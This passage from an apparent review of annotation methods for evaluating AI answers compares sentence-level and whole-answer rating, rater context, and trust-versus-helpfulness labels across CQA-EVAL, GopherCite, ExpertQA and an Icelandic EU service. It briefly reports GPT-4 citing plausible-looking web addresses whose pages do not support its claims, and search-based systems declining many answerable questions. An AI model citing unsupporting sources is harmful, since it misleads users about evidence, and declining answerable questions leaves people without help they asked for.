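Bologna and colleagues conclude that sentence labels suit correctness and whole-answer labels suit relevance. They reason that a rater can check a factual statement on its own, whereas relevance builds up over several sentences and a missing warning has no sentence to label. They draw no firm conclusion about risk disclosure because the result changes with the aggregation rule. That result may be even weaker, because at one point they describe the whole-answer figure for risk as binary. If they did use two categories there, 0.24 corresponds to 62% agreement, about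 the same as in the other two columns.

Sentence labels took nearly twice as long, 460 seconds per answer against 239. The physicians found the sentence instructions harder to follow, and one called the highlighted sentences tricky because raters still had to consider the rest of the answer. They were no more confident in one design than in the other. In a final survey, they rated sentence labelling as more demanding but less frustrating.

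Each physician also rated six answers a second time. Their correctness labels matched their own earlier ones 97% of the time for whole answers but only 86% for sentences, whereas different physicians agreed more on sentences than on whole answers. By these figures, the physicians agreed with each other about sentences more than they agreed with themselves. This is most likely noise, since each physician repeated only six answers, and Bologna and colleagues draw no conclusions from it.

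The labelling unit also changed how the three sources of answers compared.

| Average score | Correctness, whole | Correctness, sentences | Relevance, whole | Relevance, sentences | Risk, whole | Risk, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Physicians | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

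Raters judged the physicians' answers clearly the least correct when rating whole answers, but the most correct when rating one sentence at a time. These answers were also the shortest, averaging 106 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length and polish for correctness, and that rating single sentences prevented this.

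That explanation is plausible, and it would be a strong argument for sentence labels. But whole-answer raters may have had a legitimate reason to mark short answers down. The codebook requires a correct answer to be free of contradictions and logical flaws and as certain as the evidence allows. A terse answer can contain only true sentences and still sound too certain because it leaves out the exceptions. Separating the two explanations would require adding true but redundant sentences to the physicians' answers and checking whether their whole-answer scores rose, which CQA-EVAL didn't do.

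### How much of the agreement is prevalence

When the physicians rated sentences for correctness, nearly all the verdicts were passes, and Randolph's kappa does not adjust for that imbalance. The sentence-based correctness scores in the second table average 96.7% over the three sources. These scores are presumably the share of verdicts that passed, since Bologna and colleagues present the yes/no verdicts as their basis for comparing systems.

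If the physicians had given the other 3.3% of verdicts to answers chosen at random, two of them would still have agreed 0.967² + 0.033² = 93.6% of the time. Randolph's kappa would have been 0.87, compared with the reported 0.88.

The main finding changes under Fleiss' kappa, which allows for prevalence. Estimated from these averages, kappa is roughly 0.1 for verdicts built from sentences and 0.2 for whole-answer ratings, for both correctness and relevance. The contrast between the two dimensions, which was the reason for recommending different units, largely disappears, and agreement is slightly higher for whole answers on both.

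These estimates are rough because rounding in the published scores alone could move the first one anywhere from below zero to about 0.2, and the whole-answer estimates depend on treating each score as the share of favourable ratings. Bologna and colleagues have released their labels, so a proper calculation is possible. Until someone does it, the 0.90 and 0.88 are evidence that physicians rarely objected to a sentence, but hardly any evidence that different physicians objected to the same sentences.

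Percent agreement on correctness did rise from 83% to 93% or more with the sentence design, and fewer stray objections make estimates of a system's average score less noisy. But the design provides inadequate evidence for finding the one dangerous sentence in an answer.

Measuring that requires texts with enough known errors, and LongEval included a set of them. Krishna and colleagues altered a clause in each of 50 human-written summaries, by swapping a name or adding a negation, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Because half the clauses were wrong, prevalence can't explain this agreement. People can evidently agree on which clauses are false when they have the source and the errors are obvious. CQA-EVAL had too few errors to show whether physicians would agree as well on less obvious ones, such as an outdated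 dose or an overconfident prognosis.

The same problem affects CQA-EVAL's test of a model judge. Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the two codebooks and compared its labels with the average expert rating. With three-point labels, sentence instructions raised its agreement with the experts on correctness and risk disclosure but lowered it on relevance. With yes/no verdicts, they lowered agreement on all three. For correctness and relevance, GPT-4o agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and sometimes better. But a program that marked every answer correct would match 96.7% of the physicians' sentence-based verdicts on correctness, for a Randolph's kappa of 0.93, which is higher than the 0.88 between physicians.

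The relevance verdicts are also puzzling. Under the stated rule, an answer failed only if the physician rating it found none of the highlighted sentences relevant. Yet 21% of the verdicts on GPT-4's answers were fails, as were 36% of those on the physicians' answers. It is hard to believe that a fifth of GPT-4's answers had no relevant sentence among six, when the answers scored 0.91 for relevance as wholes. The codebook may explain this. Its criteria for relevance include addressing all the concerns in the question, which an answer can do but a single sentence usually can't. A physician who applied that criterion literally would reject many sentences of a good answer, while one who applied it loosely would accept them. If so, the low agreement on relevance comes partly from criteria written for a larger unit, and better sentence-level criteria might raise it.

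### What one wrong sentence does to a score

The rule that one wrong sentence fails an answer makes sense in medicine, where five good sentences don't make up for one that could hurt someone. But it also means that the longer a correct answer is, the more likely it is to fail because of a rater's mistake. If a rater wrongly flags a correct sentence with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, an answer with n sentences, all correct, fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3% and six sentences, that is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. The table gives the share of faultless answers that would fail for other values of p and n.

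| Sentences rated | 1% false alarms | 3% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 9% | 14% |
| 6 | 6% | 17% | 26% |
| 17 | 16% | 40% | 58% |

The last row matches the average number of claims per Claude Opus 4.7 answer in the news study by Wilde and colleagues. A longer answer gives both the raters and the model more chances to make a mistake.

When real errors are rare, most of the answers that fail can be faultless. Suppose 5% of six-sentence answers contain one wrong sentence, and raters catch it 80% of the time but also wrongly flag 3% of correct sentences. About 20% of all answers would then fail, and four out of five of those would contain no error. The physicians in CQA-EVAL must have wrongly flagged sentences far less often. They failed only 3.3% of answers, which implies a false-alarm rate below about 0.6% per sentence for six-sentence answers. Raters who flag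 sentences more readily, or who use a stricter codebook, could get very different results from the same answers.

One remedy is to take a majority vote of three raters on each sentence before applying the rule. A false alarm then requires two of the three to make the same mistake, so a 3% false-alarm rate drops to about 0.3% per sentence, and only 1.6% of faultless six-sentence answers fail. But a majority is less likely than a single rater to catch a subtle error. If each rater has a 40% chance of noticing one, the majority will notice it only 35% of the time. Voting works best when most raters would spot the error alone, which is another reason to test them on known errors first.

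Krishna and colleagues averaged the clause labels, so false alarms don't compound as a summary gets longer. If raters wrongly flag 3% of correct clauses, a faultless summary's expected score falls by three points out of 100, whatever its length. But averaging also gives every error the same weight. A summary with one false clause in twenty scores 95 whether that clause gets a minor character's name wrong or reverses the plot. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some clauses matter more than others, but found no consistent way to weight them.

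The relevance rule errs in the other direction. If a rater mistakenly accepts one irrelevant sentence in ten, an answer of six irrelevant sentences has a 47% chance of passing. An answer with one relevant sentence and five of padding passes as easily as an answer without padding. CQA-EVAL therefore applies the strictest possible standard to correctness and the most lenient to relevance, so a gap between the two scores is weak evidence of whether a model is better at being right or at staying on topic.

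### Rating only some of the sentences

Sentence labels are expensive, and both research groups tested rating fewer of them. Bologna and colleagues found that scores based on three sentences per answer had a rank correlation above 0.8 with scores based on six. The physicians' three-sentence scores varied less than their whole-answer ratings for correctness and risk disclosure, and only slightly more for relevance. Bologna and colleagues recommend sampling sentences to bring the cost down to about that of whole-answer rating. Krishna and colleagues had reported a similar result for half the clauses in a summary. The partial and full scores had a Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%.

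These correlations are inflated because the smaller sample is part of the larger one. Even if the six sentence labels in an answer were unrelated, the average of three would have a Pearson correlation of √(3/6), or 0.71, with the average of all six. The reported values are higher than overlap alone would produce, but a comparison with a separate set of sentences from the same answers would be more useful.

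CQA-EVAL and LongEval both simulated the shorter task by discarding labels they had already collected, so no rater actually stopped after three sentences. At CQA-EVAL's average of 77 seconds per sentence, three sentences would take about 230 seconds, slightly less than a whole-answer rating. But the time may not fall in proportion, because a rater still has to read the question and the full answer. In LongEval's test with altered clauses, raters without hints took a median of 116 seconds on each of the first five clauses of a summary and 41 seconds on clauses overall, because they got to know the source as they went. Rating fewer clauses there would mostly save the short time spent on later ones. Sampling probably saves more on a short health answer, which takes less time to get to know.

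Sampling is least suitable when errors are rare. If one sentence in a six-sentence answer is wrong, a random sample of three has a 50% chance of missing it. If two are wrong, the chance of missing both is 20%. Krishna and colleagues warn about this, but say it wasn't a problem for the summarisers of the time, whose output was full of errors. The health answers had relatively few errors. A sample of three can estimate a model's average correctness, but it can't show that an individual answer is free of errors.

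The number of sentences labelled per answer also has to stay the same across systems. With a 3% false-alarm rate per sentence, 17% of faultless answers fail when raters label six sentences and 9% fail when they label three, so a researcher who switched to sampling halfway through a study would see accuracy rise by eight points with no change in the answers.

### How much context raters need

In CQA-EVAL, raters who judged sentences could always see the whole answer. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested the effect of showing raters less. They picked one reply from each of 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Crowdworkers judged the replies with no earlier turns (messages in the conversation), with three, or with seven, which covered the full history. Three workers judged each reply on each dimension.

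For relevance, the workers decided whether the recommended film fitted the user's request. For usefulness, they rated the reply on a three-point scale and could also see what the user said next. The researchers showed them this because a film can match the request and still be one the user doesn't like. In a second round, the researchers again hid the earlier turns but added as background either the user's first request, found by searching for phrases such as "looking for", or a text written by GPT-4. The table shows the average Cohen's kappa.

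| What the workers saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier turns | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier turns | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's description of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily with more context, but agreement on usefulness peaked at three turns. Siro and colleagues trace the later drop to conversations in which the evidence conflicted. For example, the recommender suggests a film that has already come up, and the user then says they will watch it. Workers who know the history can reasonably see the reply as a pointless repetition or as a success. Workers without the history see only the user's reaction, so they agree more easily.

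With only 40 replies, most of these differences are within the margin of error. For a single pair of workers, a kappa of around 0.6 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 either way. Comparing the labels across conditions shows a larger effect. For relevance, 61% of the labels were the same with no history as with the full history. For usefulness, only 15% were the same, while picking at random from three labels would give about a third. Workers agreed fairly well on usefulness within each condition (0.64 without history and 0.56 with the full history), but the two groups usually chose different labels.

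Workers gave more favourable ratings when they saw less context. Siro and colleagues suggest that people give a reply the benefit of the doubt when they can't see grounds for an objection. If so, hiding context would bias the ratings as well as add noise, and adding more raters wouldn't remove the bias. The researchers had no ratings from the users themselves, so they couldn't determine which condition produced the right ratings.

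The best result came from one of the easiest additions to produce, the user's first request. Users in these conversations mostly wanted the same thing throughout, so the first request gave the workers nearly all the context they needed. It would probably help less in a conversation that changes subject. A model's summary can mislead raters if it misdescribes the conversation, and workers complained that the summaries left out the user's emotions.

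### Sentences and documents in translation

The debate over how much text to show raters is older in translation research. When Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) published *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, raters usually saw single sentences in random order. The paper pointed out that collecting the same number of ratings for whole documents multiplies the cost by the number of sentences in a document. But raters who see only isolated sentences miss the mistakes a machine makes when it translates each sentence without regard to the others. Some early claims that machines had matched human translators weakened once raters could see whole documents.

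Castilho (2021), in *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation*, compared three ways of rating machine translation. Eight professional translators rated 513 sentences from 14 documents, machine-translated from English into Brazilian Portuguese. They rated some sentences in isolation and others within the full document, then also gave each of those full documents a single score. Among other things, they rated how much of the original meaning the translation kept on a four-point scale. On the first half of the material, agreement on this question (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.50 for isolated sentences, 0.51 for sentences in context and 0.28 for whole documents. On the second half, it was 0.38, 0.36 and 0.18.

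Context helped Castilho's raters catch an error, even though it did not improve agreement. One of the texts was a speech by Michelle Obama that ends with "Thank you so much", which the machine had translated as *muito obrigado*, the form a man would use. Translators who saw the sentence alone agreed on the wrong label, giving it full marks, and only one of them remarked that the right form depended on the speaker. Translators who had the whole speech could spot the error. Castilho's explanation is that raters who can't tell whether a fluent sentence is right tend to accept it, and Siro and colleagues later gave a similar one.

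The translators found sentences easier and less tiring to judge in context. They liked scoring whole documents less. One had to weigh the number of mistakes against their seriousness, and another didn't know how to score a text with some excellent sentences and some missing key words. Rating a whole answer requires the same weighing, so two raters who found the same mistakes could still give different scores.

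### What context repairs

Model answers cause many of the same problems. Context shows what a pronoun refers to, and it also supplies qualifications. "Ibuprofen is safe for most adults" may deserve one label on its own and another if the next sentence excludes people with kidney disease. A codebook should specify whether raters may count that next sentence in its favour. Repetition affects helpfulness rather than trust. Advice to see a doctor is still true when it appears for the third time, but it is no longer useful, and raters need to have read the earlier sentences to know this.

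Raters can miss relevant context even when they have it. One of Castilho's translators had the full text but overlooked the evidence elsewhere in the speech and marked the masculine form as correct. Krishna and colleagues highlighted the source passages that seemed most relevant to each clause, but accuracy stayed at 92% to 93%, even when the researchers had picked the passages by hand. Fleiss' kappa was slightly lower with highlights (0.63 to 0.64) than without (0.71). Most of the raters who answered a questionnaire said they needed to read the whole source anyway.

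### What sentence labels still miss

In the largest of these experiments, breaking a document's coherence made almost no difference to the scores given by raters who could see all of it. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, collected 18,420 ratings of English texts translated into Korean. Ten professional translators scored each segment (a sentence or paragraph) from 0 to 100 and highlighted errors. They saw the segment alone, in a document translated by a single system, or in a document assembled from the output of several systems. In the assembled documents, the level of formality or the form of a name could change from one segment to the next.

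The segments scored 86.1 on average in the coherent documents and 86.9 in the stitched ones. The translators marked 2.3 errors per segment in the former and 2.4 in the latter. Statistical tests confirmed that any difference in scores was smaller than the three-point margin Kim and colleagues had set. The result for the system ranking is less certain, since its confidence interval extends below the minimum they had set.

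In a separate check, raters were asked which of two versions of a passage read like the work of a single translator. They chose the coherent version 87% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. Kim and colleagues conclude that the segment raters noticed the incoherence but had no way to record it on the rating form. If the third segment is formal and the fourth is casual, each may be a good translation of its own sentence, so a rater who scores them one at a time has no clear reason to mark down either. The experiment covered only one language pair and one kind of incoherence, and it didn't establish that the same people did both tasks. Still, it suggests that labels can miss problems raters are able to see.

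A contradiction in a model answer is the equivalent of a stitched document. Suppose the second sentence is "Take the tablets with food" and the fifth is "Take them on an empty stomach." A rater who knows the medicine will flag the wrong instruction, but other raters may flag neither or pick one arbitrarily. If two raters flag different sentences, a majority vote will clear the answer. Bologna and colleagues list errors that arise between sentences among the limits of their method, and give dosages as an example.

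Omissions are even harder to label, because there is no sentence to highlight. A sentence-level rule for risk disclosure can record that an answer mentions some risk, but not that it leaves out the one that matters. The scores in CQA-EVAL may reflect this. The physicians' answers scored 0.03 for disclosing risks when rated as wholes and 0.29 when labelled by sentence. One passing mention was enough to count under sentence labelling, while raters of whole answers were instructed to consider whether the answer covered all potential consequences.

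Adding an overall score after the sentence labels may not solve the problem, because Castilho's translators gave both and agreed least on the overall score. Kim and colleagues' check suggests that a narrower question works better, although comparing two passages, one of them deliberately broken, is much easier than judging a single answer. For contradictions, a study could ask raters whether any two sentences give incompatible advice. For omissions, Bologna and colleagues propose trying a checklist of risks, so that raters can mark each warning an answer should contain as present or missing.

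## Projects that label trust and helpfulness separately

The experiments above changed the rating form to see how this affected the ratings. Most annotation projects use one form to measure how good a system's answers are. Three such projects asked about trust and helpfulness separately, and each used a different kind of rater.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system from the AI company DeepMind that answers questions and supports each answer with a quotation from a web page. Paid crowdworkers rated its answers. In ExpertQA, by Malaviya and colleagues, specialists rated answers to questions they had written themselves. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes how five reviewers tested Evrópuvefur, an Icelandic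 service that answers questions about the European Union, before its launch. The systems in the first two projects are long out of date, so their scores matter here only for what they show about the rating.

| | GopherCite | ExpertQA | Evrópuvefur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Does the quotation convince you that the answer is true? | Is the sentence correct? Does the evidence support it? Is the source reliable? | Is the answer accurate and free of hallucinations? Is each cited source fit to use? |
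| Helpfulness | Is the answer a reasonable reply? | Is the answer useful? Is the sentence relevant? | Does the answer address the question? |
| Labelling unit | Whole answer with its quotation | Sentence, except for usefulness | Whole answer, plus each cited source |
| Raters per item | Three or six | One | One for 82% of answers, more for the rest |

### Trust tested by a quotation

GopherCite's raters saw a question and two answers, each with its quotation, and could tick two boxes for each answer. An answer was *Plausible* if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, which ruled out anything off-topic or incoherent. It was *Supported* if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters then marked the answer they *Preferred*, or a tie, and gave a reason in at least seven words. They had instructions not to look anything up, and the interface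 hid the web address, so the only source information they had was the quotation and the page's title.

These labels overlap more than their names suggest, because the codebook told raters to withhold Supported if they knew that the answer was false. Two equally careful raters could therefore have to label the same quotation differently because one of them knew more. When raters compared two answers and only one earned both labels, they had to prefer that one. Otherwise they could choose freely, though the codebook favoured helpful answers, shorter evidence and natural English.

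Menick and colleagues isolated the effect of the evidence in one comparison, by pairing each answer with different passages from the same Wikipedia article. They used 115 short factual questions with known answers from Natural Questions, a public dataset. Raters ticked both boxes for 83.5% of the answers when the passage was the one chosen by the dataset's compilers. The figure was 51.3% with the sentence closest in wording to the question and answer, 19.1% with the article's first sentence, and 3.5% with a random sentence. Since the answers stayed the same, the whole fall comes from the evidence, so the raters were clearly judging the quotation and not just ticking the box for any answer they knew to be right.

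Raters could also accept a quotation as support for a wrong answer. TruthfulQA contains questions designed to draw out false answers, such as popular misconceptions. Raters ticked both boxes for 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to these questions. In a separate task, raters saw the same answers without quotations, alongside the dataset's lists of right and wrong answers, and marked only 22.4% as truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers therefore earned both ticks without being marked truthful. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

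Under a literal reading of the codebook, that answer should have failed because everyone knows it is false. The raters' comments suggest they knew this, so they probably ticked Supported because the quotation matched the answer. Part of the gap also comes from the lists, which gave raters in the truthfulness task information that the other raters lacked.

Labelling plausibility and support separately helped to locate faults. On the short factual questions, about 90% of GopherCite's answers were plausible, so most of the failures came from the evidence. On ELI5, a set of questions that ask for plain explanations, GopherCite generated several candidate answers and kept the one that its reward model scored highest. In the version trained by reinforcement learning, the share of answers rated both plausible and supported rose from 46% with one candidate to 67% with sixteen, but the share rated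 plausible fell as the number of candidates grew. The reward model evidently favoured answers that were better supported but somewhat less plausible, and a single quality score would have recorded this as an improvement.

### Selecting raters who agree

Raters judged answers from GopherCite's best versions to be both plausible and supported for 80.0% of the short factual questions and 66.9% of the ELI5 questions. Explanations are harder to support with one quotation, which may explain the difference, but different raters also judged the two sets of questions.

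For the short factual questions, Menick and colleagues used "super raters", chosen from crowdworkers in the UK who had English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 candidates rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. The 24 who matched the researchers at least 85% of the time on Supported, Plausible and Preferred qualified, and three more rounds brought the pool to 113. Three super raters judged each answer and the majority decided. For ELI5, the researchers recruited people from outside this pool, who only had to get three of four easy practice questions right. Six of them rated each answer, because the researchers expected to discard some of the ratings.

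Selecting raters this way almost guarantees higher measured agreement. Suppose each rater matches the researchers' yes/no label with probability a, and raters make mistakes independently. Two raters then agree with each other a² + (1 − a)² of the time, which is 58% for a = 0.70 and 82% for a = 0.90. A test that kept only raters with a = 0.90 would raise agreement by 24 points over a pool with a = 0.70, with no change to the answers or the codebook. Agreement would rise further if the raters who passed also shared the researchers' mistakes.

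Luck also has a large effect on who passes a 20-item test. If the test covers a single label and the pass mark is 17 out of 20, a rater who agrees with the researchers 80% of the time in the long run will pass 41% of the time, and one who agrees 90% of the time will fail 13% of the time. Raters who pass have been lucky on average, so their agreement on the test items overstates how often they will agree with the researchers on new ones. Menick and colleagues report no agreement figure for the ratings they collected after the screening.

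This kind of selection is reasonable for Supported, because the researchers had a definite meaning in mind and a screening test can exclude people who misread the instructions. It is more of a problem for Preferred, which has no such standard beyond the two boxes, so the test partly selects people who share the researchers' taste. The researchers then trained the reward model on those people's preferences and had the same pool judge the finished system on the short factual questions. The 80.0% therefore partly measures how well GopherCite had learned to satisfy that pool, a weakness the ELI5 score doesn't have.

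*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), which also used crowdworkers to compare model answers, screened them even harder, keeping 29 of 1,000 applicants. Applicants had to match the project's in-house raters more than 85% of the time on ten comparisons, and the researchers read their written reasons. Four raters had all agreed on each of the ten comparisons, so the test didn't measure how the 29 would handle contested cases.

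High agreement among raters matters less if it doesn't make their ratings more accurate. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) tested this by comparing expert judgement with scores from crowdworkers who had passed a screening procedure for rating summaries. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the two were related.

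The voting rule also differed between GopherCite's two sets of questions. With three raters, an answer passed if at least two accepted it. With six, it needed four, because a tie counted as a failure. If each rater has a 60% chance of accepting an answer, it passes 65% of the time with three raters and 54% with six. Discarded ratings would have made the real difference smaller, but it still lowers the pass rate for ELI5, where answers were probably more contested.

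GopherCite's raters used different codebooks for short factual questions and ELI5 questions, so "preferred" meant different things in the two comparisons. For the short factual questions, answers that took less reading counted as better, and raters preferred GopherCite's answer to the human one 49.5% of the time (counting a tie as half). For the ELI5 questions, more detailed answers counted as better, up to a point, and raters preferred GopherCite's answers to popular Reddit posts 42.9% of the time. GopherCite's answers were shorter than the Reddit posts, which put them at a disadvantage under the ELI5 codebook but would not have under the other one.

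### Specialists who rate their own questions

ExpertQA has no shared rater pool. Malaviya and colleagues recruited people with formal education in a field and at least three years' work in it, and asked them for questions that had come up in their work or that they were curious about. Six systems supplied the answers, with one system answering each question. Some answered from memory, some searched before writing, and some wrote an answer and then looked for sources.

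| Label | Unit | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Whole answer | Useful, partially useful, not useful at all |
| Relevance | Sentence | Very relevant, a bit relevant, not too important, uninformative |
| Correctness | Sentence | Definitely correct, probably correct, unsure, likely incorrect, definitely incorrect |
| Support | Sentence and its evidence | Complete, partial, incomplete, missing, not applicable (broken link) |
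| Source reliability | Evidence | Reliable, somewhat reliable, not reliable at all |
| Needs a citation | Sentence | Yes, no |

In ExpertQA, the specialist who wrote a question also judges whether the answer is useful and whether it is true. The person who asked is the best judge of usefulness but may be a poor judge of truth, particularly if they asked because they didn't know. Under the codebook, specialists were to spend no more than two or three minutes checking each sentence and to skim long documents by keyword. On average they took 13.8 minutes for an answer of 5.8 sentences, or about 2.4 minutes per sentence to assign five labels and then rewrite the sentence so that it was correct and well supported. They labelled just over half the sentences "definitely correct", and Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to be more confident in so little time.

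Raters could also judge correctness partly from the evidence the system cited, so a persuasive source could raise both the support label and the correctness label. This would make a correlation between the two hard to interpret.

Even so, the separate labels show that ranking the systems by usefulness gives nearly the opposite order to ranking them by how well their citations support their answers. GPT-4 answering from memory did best on usefulness, with 87% to 89% of its answers rated useful. It also cited web addresses from memory. The domains looked right, such as NASA's for astronomy, but more than 60% of the time the page's content had nothing to do with the claim. Systems that searched first were rated useful less often (73% to 80%), but their citations more often supported the sentence completely.

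The usefulness gap is probably an underestimate. The systems that searched before writing with GPT-4 declined to answer 23% or 38% of questions, depending on where they searched, and Malaviya and colleagues excluded those refusals. If a refusal counts as not useful, the better of these two systems was useful at most 62% of the time. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring support, since a refusal makes no claims, but it means the helpfulness score covers only the questions a system answered.

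Each answer had a single rater, so there is no ordinary agreement statistic. Instead, the researchers checked the labels for 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, two fields in which they had expertise. They agreed with more than 85% of the specialists' labels for most properties. This is weaker evidence than two independent ratings, because it is easier to accept an existing label than to arrive at it unprompted. The figure is also not corrected for chance. In many fields, specialists called over 85% of sentences probably or definitely correct, so a checker who called every sentence correct would have agreed with them just as often.

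*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) later re-examined 100 support labels from ExpertQA, half positive and half negative, with less favourable results. Language models flagged suspicious labels, and two researchers then checked each of those by hand. They judged 14 of the 100 cases to be ambiguous. Of the rest, 57 ended up as supported and 29 as unsupported, so at least seven sentences that a specialist had rejected became "supported". Nobody rechecked the labels that the models had accepted, so there may be more errors. The recheck isn't definitive either, because the two researchers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the cases they inspected across the study's 14 datasets.

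ExpertQA contains only one rating per item, so when a model and a specialist disagree, it is hard to tell which of them is wrong.

### Flags on individual sources

The Icelandic project is recent enough that its results also apply to current systems. The University of Iceland runs Evrópuvefur, a service with an archive of expert articles from 2011 to 2013, and was reviving it for a referendum in August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the EU. Einarsson and colleagues generated 287 questions from the public debate and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice, once using that archive and once using an open web search.

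The five reviewers submitted 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They judged each answer yes or no on seven criteria: whether it answered the question, was factually accurate, used relevant sources, was free of hallucinations (invented content), kept to an appropriate scope, read well in Icelandic and was publishable with minor edits. Separately, they could flag any cited source as unfit. The paper calls the reviewers "domain experts", but they were social science students, one of them an undergraduate, chosen for their background in European affairs and paid about €10 per answer. That background is probably enough to recognise a partisan news site, but perhaps not to catch a subtle mistake about EU fisheries law.

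Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they saw (35%). This figure depends on a strict rule, under which one flag from one reviewer counts against the whole answer. The answers cited 5.8 sources on average, and only about 10% of all citations were flagged. ExpertQA's codebook did the reverse, counting the evidence for a sentence with several sources as reliable as long as some of them were. Its specialists still rated the sources for 51% of medical claims as less than reliable. The 35% and 51% figures can't be compared, because one weak source among several good ones would count against an Icelandic answer but not against an ExpertQA sentence.

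The flags also cover more than trust. Reviewers could flag a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and they chose untrustworthy for 87 of 110 flags. They explained 77 of these flags in comments. Most objections concern reliability, such as partisan outlets and opinion pieces, but six comments are about broken links and two are about paywalls, though a page behind a paywall may still be trustworthy. In another fifteen, reviewers asked for a primary source instead of a secondary one. One reviewer flagged a source that backed a factual claim in one answer but found the same source "very appropriate" in an answer about public opinion. So reviewers were sometimes judging how the answer used a source, which a single trust score for each website would not have captured.

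Einarsson and colleagues then asked whether an ordinary quality review would have caught the answers with bad sources.

| Web-search answers that passed | With a flagged source | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 90% | 93% |
| Appropriate scope | 90% | 95% |
| No hallucinations | 84% | 92% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 73% | 83% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 47% | 81% |
| Sources relevant | 33% | 81% |

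The first four differences are not statistically significant, but the paper's conclusion that fluency and topical fit "carry no signal" about the sources is too strong. The flagged answers did worse on all four criteria, and with 65 answers in one group and 122 in the other, the 95% interval for the difference in language quality runs from about −3 to 23 points. It is safer to conclude that these criteria are poor at detecting bad sources. Most answers with a flagged source passed each criterion, so a reviewer who checked only fluency and topical fit would have missed most of the bad sources.

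The gap on "publishable" is large and significant but has several possible explanations. Einarsson and colleagues suggest that reviewers judging the answer as a whole sensed a problem that the narrower criteria missed. But the same reviewer gave the flag and the verdict in one sitting, and a reviewer who has just rejected a source has an obvious reason to say that the answer needs more than minor edits.

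Differences in how lenient reviewers are could produce the same pattern. Suppose a strict reviewer flags 60 of 100 answers and calls 50 publishable, while a lenient one flags 10 of 100 and calls 90 publishable, and that each reviewer's flags are unrelated to their verdicts. In the pooled ratings, 56% of flagged answers are called publishable, against 78% of unflagged ones. Strictness probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, because a reviewer who was strict about everything would also have widened the gap on the other criteria. Comparing flagged and unflagged answers within each reviewer's own ratings would help settle whether it does.

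The separate criteria were more informative about refusals. Reviewers said that 91.5% of web-search answers addressed the question, but only 48.5% of archive answers did. When the archive lacked the material, the model usually said so. Among answers that addressed the question, archive and web answers were about equally accurate, and reviewers called 87% of the archive answers publishable, against 72% of the web answers. A single overall score would have made the archive's answers look worse, when its limitation was coverage.

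Yet reviewers didn't fully separate accuracy from helpfulness. They rated 71% of all archive answers as accurate, and 89% of those that addressed the question, which implies that they rated only about 54% of the rest as accurate. But 87% of the answers that didn't address the question included a disclaimer that the archive had too little information, and an answer that mostly says it can't answer makes few claims that could be wrong. Some reviewers probably marked answers as inaccurate because they were unhelpful, in which case the 71% partly measures helpfulness. A "not applicable" option for refusals might have prevented this.

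### How far the reviewers agreed

The interface prioritized unreviewed answers, so only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer. Einarsson and colleagues call the agreement figures exploratory for this reason and use AC1 as their main coefficient.

| Criterion | Same verdict | AC1 | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate scope | 87.8% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 77.2% | 0.69 | 0.14 |
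| No hallucinations | 73.5% | 0.66 | −0.21 |
| Factually accurate | 75.6% | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Sources relevant | 75.6% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Answers the question | 65.9% | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Publishable with minor edits | 63.0% | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The paper attributes the negative kappa for hallucinations to the prevalence effect, because reviewers judged nearly all answers to be free of them, but the coefficients imply that about 13% of the verdicts reported one. Two reviewers reporting hallucinations at random at that rate would have agreed on about 77% of the answers, slightly more than the real reviewers did. The real reviewers disagreed on 26.5% of the answers, so almost every report must have come from only one of the two. The sample is small, and chance alone would have produced only one or two joint reports. Still, there is no sign that these reviewers could recognise the same hallucinations,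 although an AC1 of 0.66 suggests that they could.

Raw agreement on source relevance is almost the same (75.6%) and AC1 is lower, but a kappa of 0.49 means that reviewers often rejected the same answers. They shared a standard more clearly on this criterion than on any other trust criterion. This may be because it takes less specialist knowledge to see that a page is off the subject than to spot an invented detail.

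Agreement on whether an answer addressed the question was surprisingly low for such a simple-sounding criterion. Refusals may be the reason too. One reviewer could see "the archive doesn't cover this" as an honest reply and another as no reply, and the paper is inconsistent as well, since such a reply is a failure on its rating form but good behaviour in its discussion. A sentence in the codebook would have settled how to rate these replies.

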